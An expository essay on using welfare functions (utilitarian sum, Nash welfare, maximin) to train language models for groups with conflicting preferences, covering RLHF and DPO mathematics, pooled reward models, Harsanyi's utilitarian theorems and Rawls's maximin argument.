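# Welfare functions as training objectives for AI models that serve several groups

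## Background: training one model on the preferences of several groups

A welfare function combines measures of how well off several people or groups are into a single number. Economists and philosophers have long used welfare functions to compare policies that help some people and hurt others. AI researchers also use them as training objectives for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when the people a model serves want different things from it.

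Groups of users often want different answers to the same question. Some want a short, blunt answer to a medical question, while others want every caveat. A developer who trains one model for all of them needs a way to weigh one group's satisfaction against another's. The three most common rules are the utilitarian sum, which adds up the groups' satisfaction; Nash welfare, which multiplies it together; and maximin, which counts only the satisfaction of the worst-off group. All three require a number for how satisfied each group is, which usually comes from the standard method of training on human comparisons.

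### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples to answer questions, and then learns which of its answers people prefer. This third step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one part of a longer process that now also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify in advance.

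Preference training starts with a person reading a prompt and two answers and marking the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes this process shortly before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which is efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data could rarely show where people disagreed. Lambert reports that in most of today's popular preference datasets, a strong AI model judges the answers instead.

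The next step turns choices into scores. Developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them. Comparisons therefore cannot determine a zero point for the reward scale.

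Developers then fit a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each recorded comparison, with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below. Minimizing the loss over the whole dataset yields the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The fitted model can score answers that nobody has compared.

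Last comes the training of the language model itself. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, which gives every possible answer a probability, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over prompts and the answers that $\pi$ produces, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

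The best model under this objective, $\pi^*(y\mid x)$, is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If two answers are equally probable under the reference model and one scores a single point higher, the trained model produces the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. A seemingly minor error in how the reward combines people's judgments can therefore become a large one in the trained model, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

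Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that removes the need for a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best model to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels. The result is a loss on the language model's own probabilities, $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\big)$, which developers can minimize directly on the recorded comparisons, without reinforcement learning. Lambert judges DPO slightly weaker than reinforcement learning but still widely used because it is much simpler.

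### Group values and welfare functions

Everything so far assumes one reward for everybody. To train for several groups, developers can keep a label on each comparison that records which group it came from, and fit a separate group reward $r_g(x,y)$ to each group's comparisons. The group value is the average group reward that the model earns over prompts and sampled answers:

$$V_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

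A model now has one value for each group, $V_1,\dots,V_n$. A welfare function $W$ combines these into one number, and the training objective becomes $W(V_1,\dots,V_n)$ minus the same KL penalty as before.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) separates the statistical problem of learning what each group wants from the normative problem of deciding how to combine those preferences, which no amount of data can settle. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) makes the same distinction and adds that the statistical problem is itself difficult, since one person's comparisons may be too few to fit an accurate model.

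Give each group a weight $w_g$, with the weights adding up to 1. The three basic rules are then:

- The utilitarian sum, $\sum_g w_g V_g$. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the same form for individuals, with a weight on each person's welfare.
- Nash welfare, $\prod_g V_g^{\,w_g}$, which is a weighted geometric mean and needs positive values.
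- Maximin, $\min_g V_g$, which has no weights at all.

Common welfare functions belong to one family of averages, the power means, which also includes many intermediate rules. The designer must also choose how to weight the groups. Zhong and colleagues weight all groups equally and say that this is a normative decision. Another option is to weight groups by size.

A small example shows how far apart the rules can be. Suppose one group makes up 80% of a model's users and another the remaining 20%, and the model has to settle on one of three answers to a question. Each group's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 on a shared scale, which is an assumption, because comparisons alone do not supply such a scale. With weights equal to population shares, the numbers are:

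| Answer | Large group (80%) | Small group (20%) | Weighted sum | Nash welfare | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The sum is highest at X, Nash welfare is highest at Y, and the minimum value is highest at Z, so three rules that all seem reasonable produce three different models from the same data.

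The move from X to Y shows why. Each member of the large group loses 0.20, and each member of the small group gains 0.35. Weighted by population, the loss is 0.16 and the gain is 0.07, so the sum falls. Nash welfare depends on proportional changes instead. The large group keeps 78% of its value, while the small group's value rises to four and a half times its old level, which is enough to raise the product even though the small group's weight is only 0.2. From Y to Z, the small group's value rises by only about a fifth, and the product falls. Under maximin, the large group's losses do not count until it becomes the worst-off group, and at Z the two groups have equal values.

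### One compromise or a different answer for each group

The example assumes a single compromise model, which responds to everyone in the same way. A group-conditioned model instead receives the user's group as an input and may answer each group differently. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds one by adding the group's name or description to the prompt.

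Where this is possible, much of the conflict goes away. A model that gave X to the large group and Z to the small one would have values of 0.90 and 0.55. Its weighted sum would be 0.83 and its Nash welfare about 0.82, both higher than any single answer achieves, and its lowest value would equal the highest minimum any single answer achieves. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a starker example with two equally common types of user and two answers, where each type values one answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed policy, even one that picks at random, yields an average of 1/2, while a model that knows the user's type yields 1. The paper also notes that chatbots with user accounts already have information about the user from custom instructions, settings and memory.

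Welfare functions are still useful when a model is conditioned on the user's group. A user may belong to several groups that want different things but still gets one answer, and members of the same group disagree. Some answers also affect people other than the user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggested conditioning on groups in 2022, but cautioned that such models might still affect broader society and that someone would have to decide whose preferences to condition on. The groups also share one set of model parameters, and Ramesh and colleagues point out that a group with little data, or with preferences that are harder to learn, can end up with a worse fit than the rest. They therefore train their group-conditioned model with an objective that favors the worst-fitted group.

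### What pooling already decides

The standard practice is pooled training, in which developers discard the group labels, or never collect them, and fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. This can seem to avoid the choice of a welfare function.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the pooled loss is smallest when the model's preference probabilities equal the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. In the example above, suppose each group supplies comparisons in proportion to its size and its members always choose the answer they value more. The large group ranks the answers X, Y, Z, and the small group ranks them in reverse. X then wins 80% of its comparisons with Y and with Z, and Y wins 80% of its comparisons with Z.

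Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such percentages ranks answers by their Borda score, given unlimited data and the freedom to score each answer independently. The Borda score comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule and is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Against the two other answers, X scores 80%, Y 50% and Z 20%. X comes first, as it did under the utilitarian sum, but the two rules can rank answers differently because pooled choices record how often people prefer an answer, not how strongly.

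The ranking also depends on details of data collection that people may not have thought of as ethical choices. If the two groups supplied equal numbers of comparisons, every pair would split 50–50 and X, Y and Z would all receive the same pooled reward. Zhong and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which two halves of a population rank three answers in opposite orders and both value the middle one at 1/2. A reward model fitted to the pooled data cannot identify the middle answer as the compromise, but Nash welfare and maximin both select it if the group labels are kept.

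Many developers reduce each pair of answers to a majority verdict before fitting the model. That turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. A majority of 51% then counts as much as one of 80%. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of an answer to the data can also change the rewards that the model learns for the other answers.

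The Borda result describes an ideal case, and real reward models can behave worse. They score all answers with the same parameters, so fitting one comparison disturbs the fit of another. Halpern and colleagues prove that a fitted linear reward model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Chakraborty and colleagues showed the effect of pooling on a minority in a 2024 experiment with film-review data, in which a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. A language model trained on the single pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

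When developers pool data from several groups, the statistical procedure that fits the pooled reward determines how much each group counts, as Zhong and colleagues observe. Every way of pooling implies a choice of the kind that a welfare function makes explicit.

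## Adding up satisfaction: the utilitarian sum and its weights

For most of utilitarianism's history, its many followers gave little argument for summing people's welfare. Bentham told readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person. Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding in two papers in the 1950s, and AI researchers still cite him when they train models on a weighted sum of people's rewards.

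### Harsanyi's two theorems

Both theorems rely on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The theory measures how much someone values a thing by the gambles they would accept for it. If a person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a 50–50 chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry lies halfway between the other two on that person's scale. Economists call the numbers on this scale von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A gamble's value is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

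Harsanyi's 1953 argument imagines an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states its premises: the morally better option is the one this observer would prefer, the observer obeys expected utility theory, and the observer adopts each person's own tastes when imagining that person's life. In a society of $n$ people, the observer treats a policy as a gamble with a 1 in $n$ chance of living each person's life under it, so the policy's value is the average of everybody's utilities. John Rawls later put people in a similar position of ignorance and argued that they would choose maximin instead.

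The aggregation theorem, which Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, added two years later, needs no observer. It has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory.
- The moral ranking of gambles obeys it too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this ex ante Pareto.

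From these premises it follows that the moral ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little more than a coin. Put Ann and Bob each on a scale from 0 (their worst outcome) to 1 (their best), and let $W(a,b)$ be the overall value when Ann's utility is $a$ and Bob's is $b$, with $W(0,0)=0$ and $W(1,1)=1$. In a "shared" toss, heads gives $(a,b)$ and tails gives $(0,0)$. In a "split" toss, heads gives $(a,0)$ and tails gives $(0,b)$. Ann has an even chance of $a$ or 0 in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of $b$ or 0 in both. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall:

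$$\tfrac12 W(a,b) = \tfrac12 W(a,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,b).$$

Overall value therefore splits into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. By the definition of her scale, Ann finds $a$ for certain exactly as good as a gamble that gives her 1 with probability $a$ and 0 otherwise. Bob stays at 0 either way, so $W(a,0) = a\,W(1,0)$. The same reasoning applies to Bob, and the result is

$$W(a,b) = w_A\,a + w_B\,b, \qquad w_A = W(1,0),\quad w_B = W(0,1).$$

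The controversial step is treating the two tosses as equally good. The split toss always leaves one person with nothing while the other does well, and someone who cares about equality for its own sake may think that worse. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves lists this concern among the principled reasons for rejecting ex ante Pareto.

The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob, an assumption Harsanyi did not state explicitly until 1992. A model that gives everyone the same answer cannot produce every such combination. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem still holds without the assumption, but the weights may then no longer be unique.

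### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's result about adding up utilities proved nothing about adding up welfare. John Weymark later formalized the objection. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, which makes them cautious about gambles. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other none, the total is 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them, but the sum of utilities is higher for the equal split. All of Harsanyi's premises can hold here, yet they lead to prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

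Harsanyi was not persuaded. He thought using these utilities to represent people's interests while refusing to call them welfare would be an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point and look for the missing premise. They need to assume that people are neutral about risks to their own well-being, so that a sure 5 is exactly as good as an even chance of 10 or nothing. They admit that this looks implausible at first but defend it indirectly, arguing that impartiality requires everyone to have the same utility scale and hence the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality stands out among the possible attitudes because it is symmetric. This is a fairly weak reason to accept a premise on which their argument depends so heavily.

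Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning for Harsanyi to get wrong. People could tell which of two lives went better, much as they can tell which of two boxes is bigger. But "twice as big" could mean twice the side length or twice the volume, and someone has to choose. On this view, Harsanyi proposed a reasonable unit of well-being and then showed that utilitarianism is true when well-being is measured in that unit. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) examined a different defense, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He granted that it identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it settled the normative question.

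The rewards used to train language models create a further gap, because they come from neither gambles nor any measure of welfare. A Bradley–Terry reward measures how consistently people choose one answer over another. Someone who always picks the answer with British spelling will appear to have a very strong preference, even if spelling hardly matters to them. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training models on the preferences of people who disagree, uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify summing utilities, but notes that its own utilities apply to fixed outcomes while the theorem's apply to gambles. The theorem supports adding up group rewards only if those rewards rise in proportion to Harsanyi's utilities, which the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee.

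### A weighted sum is a single reward

The sum is also much easier to implement than maximin or Nash welfare. Group values are averages of group rewards, and a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sum:

$$\sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_g w_g\, r_g(x,y)\Big].$$

A developer can fit one reward model per group, score each sampled answer with all of them, and use the weighted average of the scores as the reward in an unmodified reinforcement learning program. Adding a constant to one group's scores does not change how the answers rank, since it shifts every answer's total equally. But multiplying a group's scores by 2 has the same effect as doubling its weight, so the scale of the rewards matters as much as the weights.

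*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* takes this simplification further for models that choose between two options. The paper describes each option by a list of features and assumes that each person's utility is a weighted total of those features, with person $n$'s weights given by a vector $\theta_n$. Welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters, because the model's choice probabilities follow an S-shaped curve. The paper therefore summarizes a model by its "impact", a vector $\psi$ that records how much of each feature the model's choices deliver, on average, compared with choosing at random. Person $n$'s welfare is then the dot product $\theta_n \cdot \psi$.

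The achievable impacts form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Maximizing the utilitarian sum is a linear optimization problem: finding the point in this solid that is farthest in the direction of the weighted average preference $\sum_n w_n\theta_n$. The best point is normally a corner, where the model always picks the option with the higher weighted utility. A designer can also add constraints, such as a cap on the harm to any one group, and still work with the same solid.

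The paper illustrates the method with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The result assumes that the designer already knows everyone's preferences and that the chosen features capture them.

### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Ann's scale comes entirely from her own choices among gambles, so nothing fixes how a unit on her scale compares with a unit on Bob's. Greaves concedes that the theorem establishes only weighted utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which swapping Ann's level of well-being with Bob's makes an outcome neither better nor worse. But we can apply that principle only if we can already compare Ann's well-being with Bob's.

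The weights that designers give to groups can change which answer wins. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of reward, and the other 30% prefer B by 4 units, on a scale that is comparable between the groups. Suppose also that the smaller group supplied only 10% of the comparisons. If $w$ is the smaller group's weight, A's lead over B in the weighted sum is $(1-w) - 4w = 1 - 5w$, so B wins when $w$ is above 0.2. B therefore wins if designers weight the groups by their share of users ($w = 0.3$), but A wins if they use each group's share of the comparisons ($w = 0.1$).

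| Basis for the weights | Smaller group's weight | A's lead over B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | 0.30 | −0.5 | B |
| Equal per group | 0.50 | −1.5 | B |
| Share of the data | 0.10 | +0.5 | A |
| Inverse data size | 0.90 | −3.5 | B |

Weighting groups by head count fits the impartial observer best, because an observer with an equal chance of being each person has a 70% chance of being in the larger group. Equal weights per group would suit an observer who first drew a group at random and then a person within it. Each member of the smaller group then counts 2.3 times as much as each member of the larger one. That may be right when the groups are, for example, two language communities with equal standing. But the weights also depend on where someone draws the group boundaries, since splitting a group in two doubles its weight relative to the others.

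When nobody chooses the weights, each group's weight is its share of the data. This is hard to defend on principle, because it gives the most influence to whichever group labeled the most examples, and that may reflect only whom a contractor managed to hire.

Weighting by inverse data size can mean two things that are easy to confuse. In the table, each group's average reward is weighted in proportion to one over its number of comparisons, which reverses the original imbalance and gives the smaller group 90% of the influence. If a developer instead divides the loss on each comparison by the number of comparisons from that group, the two groups get equal total weight. To weight groups by head count when the data is unbalanced, the developer can multiply the loss on each comparison by its group's population share divided by its data share, as survey researchers do. This factor is 3 for the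 smaller group and about 0.78 for the larger. All these corrections magnify the errors in a reward model trained on few examples.

### Why pooling differs from summing

Even with good weights on the comparisons, pooled training does not give the same result as the utilitarian sum, because pooling averages the groups' choice probabilities, while the sum averages their rewards.

Take the same two groups and let each supply comparisons in proportion to its size. Members of the larger group choose A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and members of the smaller group with probability $\sigma(-4) = 0.02$. The pooled probability is

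$$0.7 \times 0.73 + 0.3 \times 0.02 \approx 0.52,$$

so the pooled reward model puts A slightly ahead, while the sum puts B ahead by 0.5. Training widens the difference. If the reference model finds A and B equally likely and the KL penalty has strength 0.1, a model trained on the pooled reward produces A about twice as often as B. Trained on the sum, it produces B about 150 times as often as A.

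Under pooling, the smaller group could not win here however strong its preference. Even if its members chose B every time, the pooled probability of A would be 0.51. Each comparison records which option a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it, so once people choose B nearly always, a stronger preference barely changes the data. With these preferences, the smaller group needs 32% of the comparisons to win under pooling but only 20% of the weight to win under the sum.

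The disagreement disappears when preferences are weak. If the gaps were 0.1 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 4, the pooled probability of A would be 0.49, and pooling would pick B, as the sum does. Near zero the S-shaped curve is almost a straight line, so averaging probabilities amounts to averaging rewards. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) attribute the problem to the same curve. If the chance of a vote were a linear function of the voter's utility, counting votes would measure total utility without bias.

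Ignoring intensity has an advantage, though, because people who know that a developer will add up the strength of their preferences have a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact* studies rules under which nobody gains by misreporting, including random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and follows that person's preferences. The paper shows that pooled training behaves like this rule on average, provided people always choose the option they prefer and each person's share of the labeling is the same for every kind of question.

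### What pooling does to a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues tried in 2024 to put a lower limit on the harm. They compared the parameters of the pooled reward model, $\phi^*$, with the parameters $\phi_u^*$ that would fit group $u$ alone, and proved that

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the feedback, $\epsilon$ measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of the other groups, and $D$ limits the size of the reward model's features. A second bound shows that the mismatch carries over to the language model, where the gap between what group $u$ gets from the pooled model and what it would get from a model trained for it alone also grows with $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$.

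The paper calls this an impossibility result for training on a single reward. That is true but less damning than it sounds, because the result compares the model with each group's own ideal model. When groups conflict, no single model can match every group's ideal, so a model trained on the utilitarian sum would fall short too. The bound is also not very sensitive to group size, rising by a factor of only 1.8 when a group's share drops from one half to one eleventh.

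Their experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, trained a single reward model on mixtures of the groups' annotations, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
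| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. Most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at 2:1, so a group does not have to be tiny to lose out.

The last column shows how much the choice of weights matters even in reporting results. Each total is the average of the two groups' accuracies, which weights the groups equally, and it falls clearly from 1:1 to 10:1. Weighted by head count instead, accuracy at 10:1 is 0.689, practically the same as at 1:1, so pooling would appear not to have reduced overall accuracy.

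*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons. One pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly. Separate models for three automatically detected clusters predicted 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The study is small, and its evidence is weaker than these figures make it appear.

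The study attributes its result to majority dominance, but each of the three preference profiles had 20 raters, so none had a majority. The reward models were simple logistic regressions, and nobody used them to train a language model. The study also compares pooling the groups with scoring each one separately. This comparison supports group-conditioned models, but it doesn't settle whether a single compromise should use the sum.

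### How far pooling falls short of the best average

A utilitarian might accept that minorities lose out under pooling if average satisfaction were still high. Gölz and colleagues tested this defense with a measure called distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method delivers. In the example above, let the larger group value A at 0.25 and B at 0, and the smaller group value A at 0 and B at 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always giving A then yields an average of 0.175, and always giving B yields 0.30, so a method that picks A has a distortion of at least 1.7.

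Some distortion is unavoidable. Let $s$ be the sharpness of people's choices, so that someone who values one answer more than another by $d$ picks it with probability $\sigma(sd)$. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

This limit is about 1.08 when $s = 1$ and about 5 when $s = 10$. It rises because sharper choices show which answer people prefer but hide how much they prefer it. Standard RLHF looked far worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues found cases in which its distortion grows exponentially with $s$ when a KL penalty holds the model close to its reference model.

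*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces that explosion to a mismatch in the data. Annotators may compare answers from one source while the KL penalty ties the model to another. Let $B$ be the logarithm of the largest ratio between an answer's probabilities in the two sources. If that ratio is 100, $B$ is about 4.6. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion of RLHF is roughly proportional to $sB$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With no mismatch it is proportional to $s$, which is the best that any method can guarantee, up to a constant. The analysis covers a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards.

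The subtitle of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", which is fair as a correction to the exponential result. The paper's lay summary goes further, describing the matched case as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because a method with the best possible guarantee can still deliver only a small fraction of the best average in the worst case when choices are sharp.

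Developers who pool comparisons from several groups should collect them on the reference model's own answers rather than reuse a dataset of other models' answers. This protects only average satisfaction, which can be high even when the reward model predicts a minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip would.

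## Putting the worst-off first: Rawls's argument and Harsanyi's objections

Under maximin, a high average does not make up for a badly served group. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defense of this kind of priority for the worst-off in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

### The original position

Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society's main institutions without knowing who they would be in that society. He called this situation the original position, and the missing knowledge the veil of ignorance. The people choosing don't know their class, talents, religion or life plans, or whether they enjoy taking risks. They do know general facts about economics and psychology. Each wants to do well, but nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage.

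Unlike Harsanyi's impartial observer, they have no probabilities to work with.

Rawls argued that they would agree on two principles. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, a paper applying his theory to AI, quotes both in full. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This last requirement is called the difference principle. The liberties take priority, so a society may not trade them for economic gains.

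Rawls supported these principles by analogy with the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst outcome. He illustrated the rule with three possible decisions whose results, in hundreds of dollars, depend on which of three circumstances holds, which is unknown. The last column gives each decision's average result if the circumstances are equally likely.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Average |
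|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | 4.3 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 |

Maximin selects the third decision, which guarantees a gain of at least $500. That decision also has the highest average gain if the three circumstances are equally likely, so Rawls's example doesn't distinguish his rule from Harsanyi's. The two rules disagree only if circumstance 1 is unlikely. If its probability is below about 21% and the other two are equally likely, the second decision has the highest average. Maximin would still select the third if the probability of circumstance 1 were one in a million.

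Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. He thought it reasonable when three conditions hold:

- The chooser has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls claimed that the original position meets all three conditions. His two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, while utilitarianism might let a majority restrict a small religious group's freedom if the majority gained enough. The choosers must also be able to keep their agreement whoever they turn out to be, and they could not honestly promise to accept such a restriction. In later work, Rawls put little weight on the first condition and relied on the other two.

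This is a much better argument for guaranteed liberties than for the difference principle, as Rawls came to accept. A society could secure the liberties and a minimum income, and then maximize average welfare. The income floor prevents the worst outcomes, so the third condition no longer holds. Rawls appealed to reciprocity to argue against this arrangement. People start from equal shares, and some may have more only if this also benefits those with the least. He still favored the difference principle but called the result less decisive.

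### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, first attacked maximin as a rule for personal decisions. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is.

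Harsanyi then attacked maximin as a moral principle. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia: an otherwise healthy person who would recover fully, or a person with terminal cancer who would gain a few months. The difference principle, as Harsanyi read it, requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another example, a society must spend a surplus either on advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician or on training that would bring a severely disabled person a very slight improvement. Maximin requires the training, however many other people would have to give up their education to make it possible.

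Harsanyi also denied that anyone can choose under uncertainty without using probabilities, at least implicitly. A person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain, or nearly so, and Harsanyi saw no reason to believe this about one's place in society. Assuming an equal chance of occupying each place, by contrast, expresses the moral idea that everyone's interests deserve the same weight.

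Rawls had two answers. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and set out to defend only the first. This distinction answers the Chicago job example, which involves an uncertain choice. He answered the medical and educational examples by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions rather than for a doctor's patients.

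In a postscript, Harsanyi dismissed the second answer as "singularly inept" and asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply. A health service must also decide whether to prioritize patients by how sick they are or by how much they would benefit from treatment, and its decision affects hundreds of thousands of people.

Harsanyi is right that numbers alone cannot matter, but Rawls's restriction depends on more than numbers. The difference principle compares whole economic systems in which everyone already has equal liberties and fair opportunities. Critics had pointed out that it would forbid a gain of a billion dollars for the rich if the poorest lost a penny. Rawls replied that such choices do not arise in a well-designed economy, because the government could tax some of the billion and give it to the poorest. His defense therefore relies on facts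 about economies, and anyone who uses maximin elsewhere has to check whether similar facts hold there.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls excluded probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity between separate people, while Harsanyi included them to model an impersonal concern for everybody. He argues that people often mistake their disagreement for a technical one about decision theory. If he is right, no theorem about rational choice can settle it.

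### What "Rawlsian" means for reward scores

Papers on language models often call maximin Rawlsian. Rawls's difference principle has the same form, but it concerns what he called primary goods rather than satisfaction. Primary goods are things people need whatever they want from life, and they include rights and liberties, a free choice of occupation, positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. In the simplest version of his theory, the least advantaged are the people with the lowest income and wealth.

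Rawls's measure of how well off people are leaves out how happy they are and how much they get what they want. He wanted a measure that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept and check. Under this measure, nobody gets a larger share for having expensive tastes, either.

This choice weakens Harsanyi's medical example. If income and wealth define the least advantaged group, a rich man with terminal cancer is not in it, so the difference principle does not assign him the antibiotic. Rawls avoids the objection only because his principle does not rank people by their overall welfare. The objection still applies to maximin over reward scores, which compares groups only by their satisfaction on a single scale.

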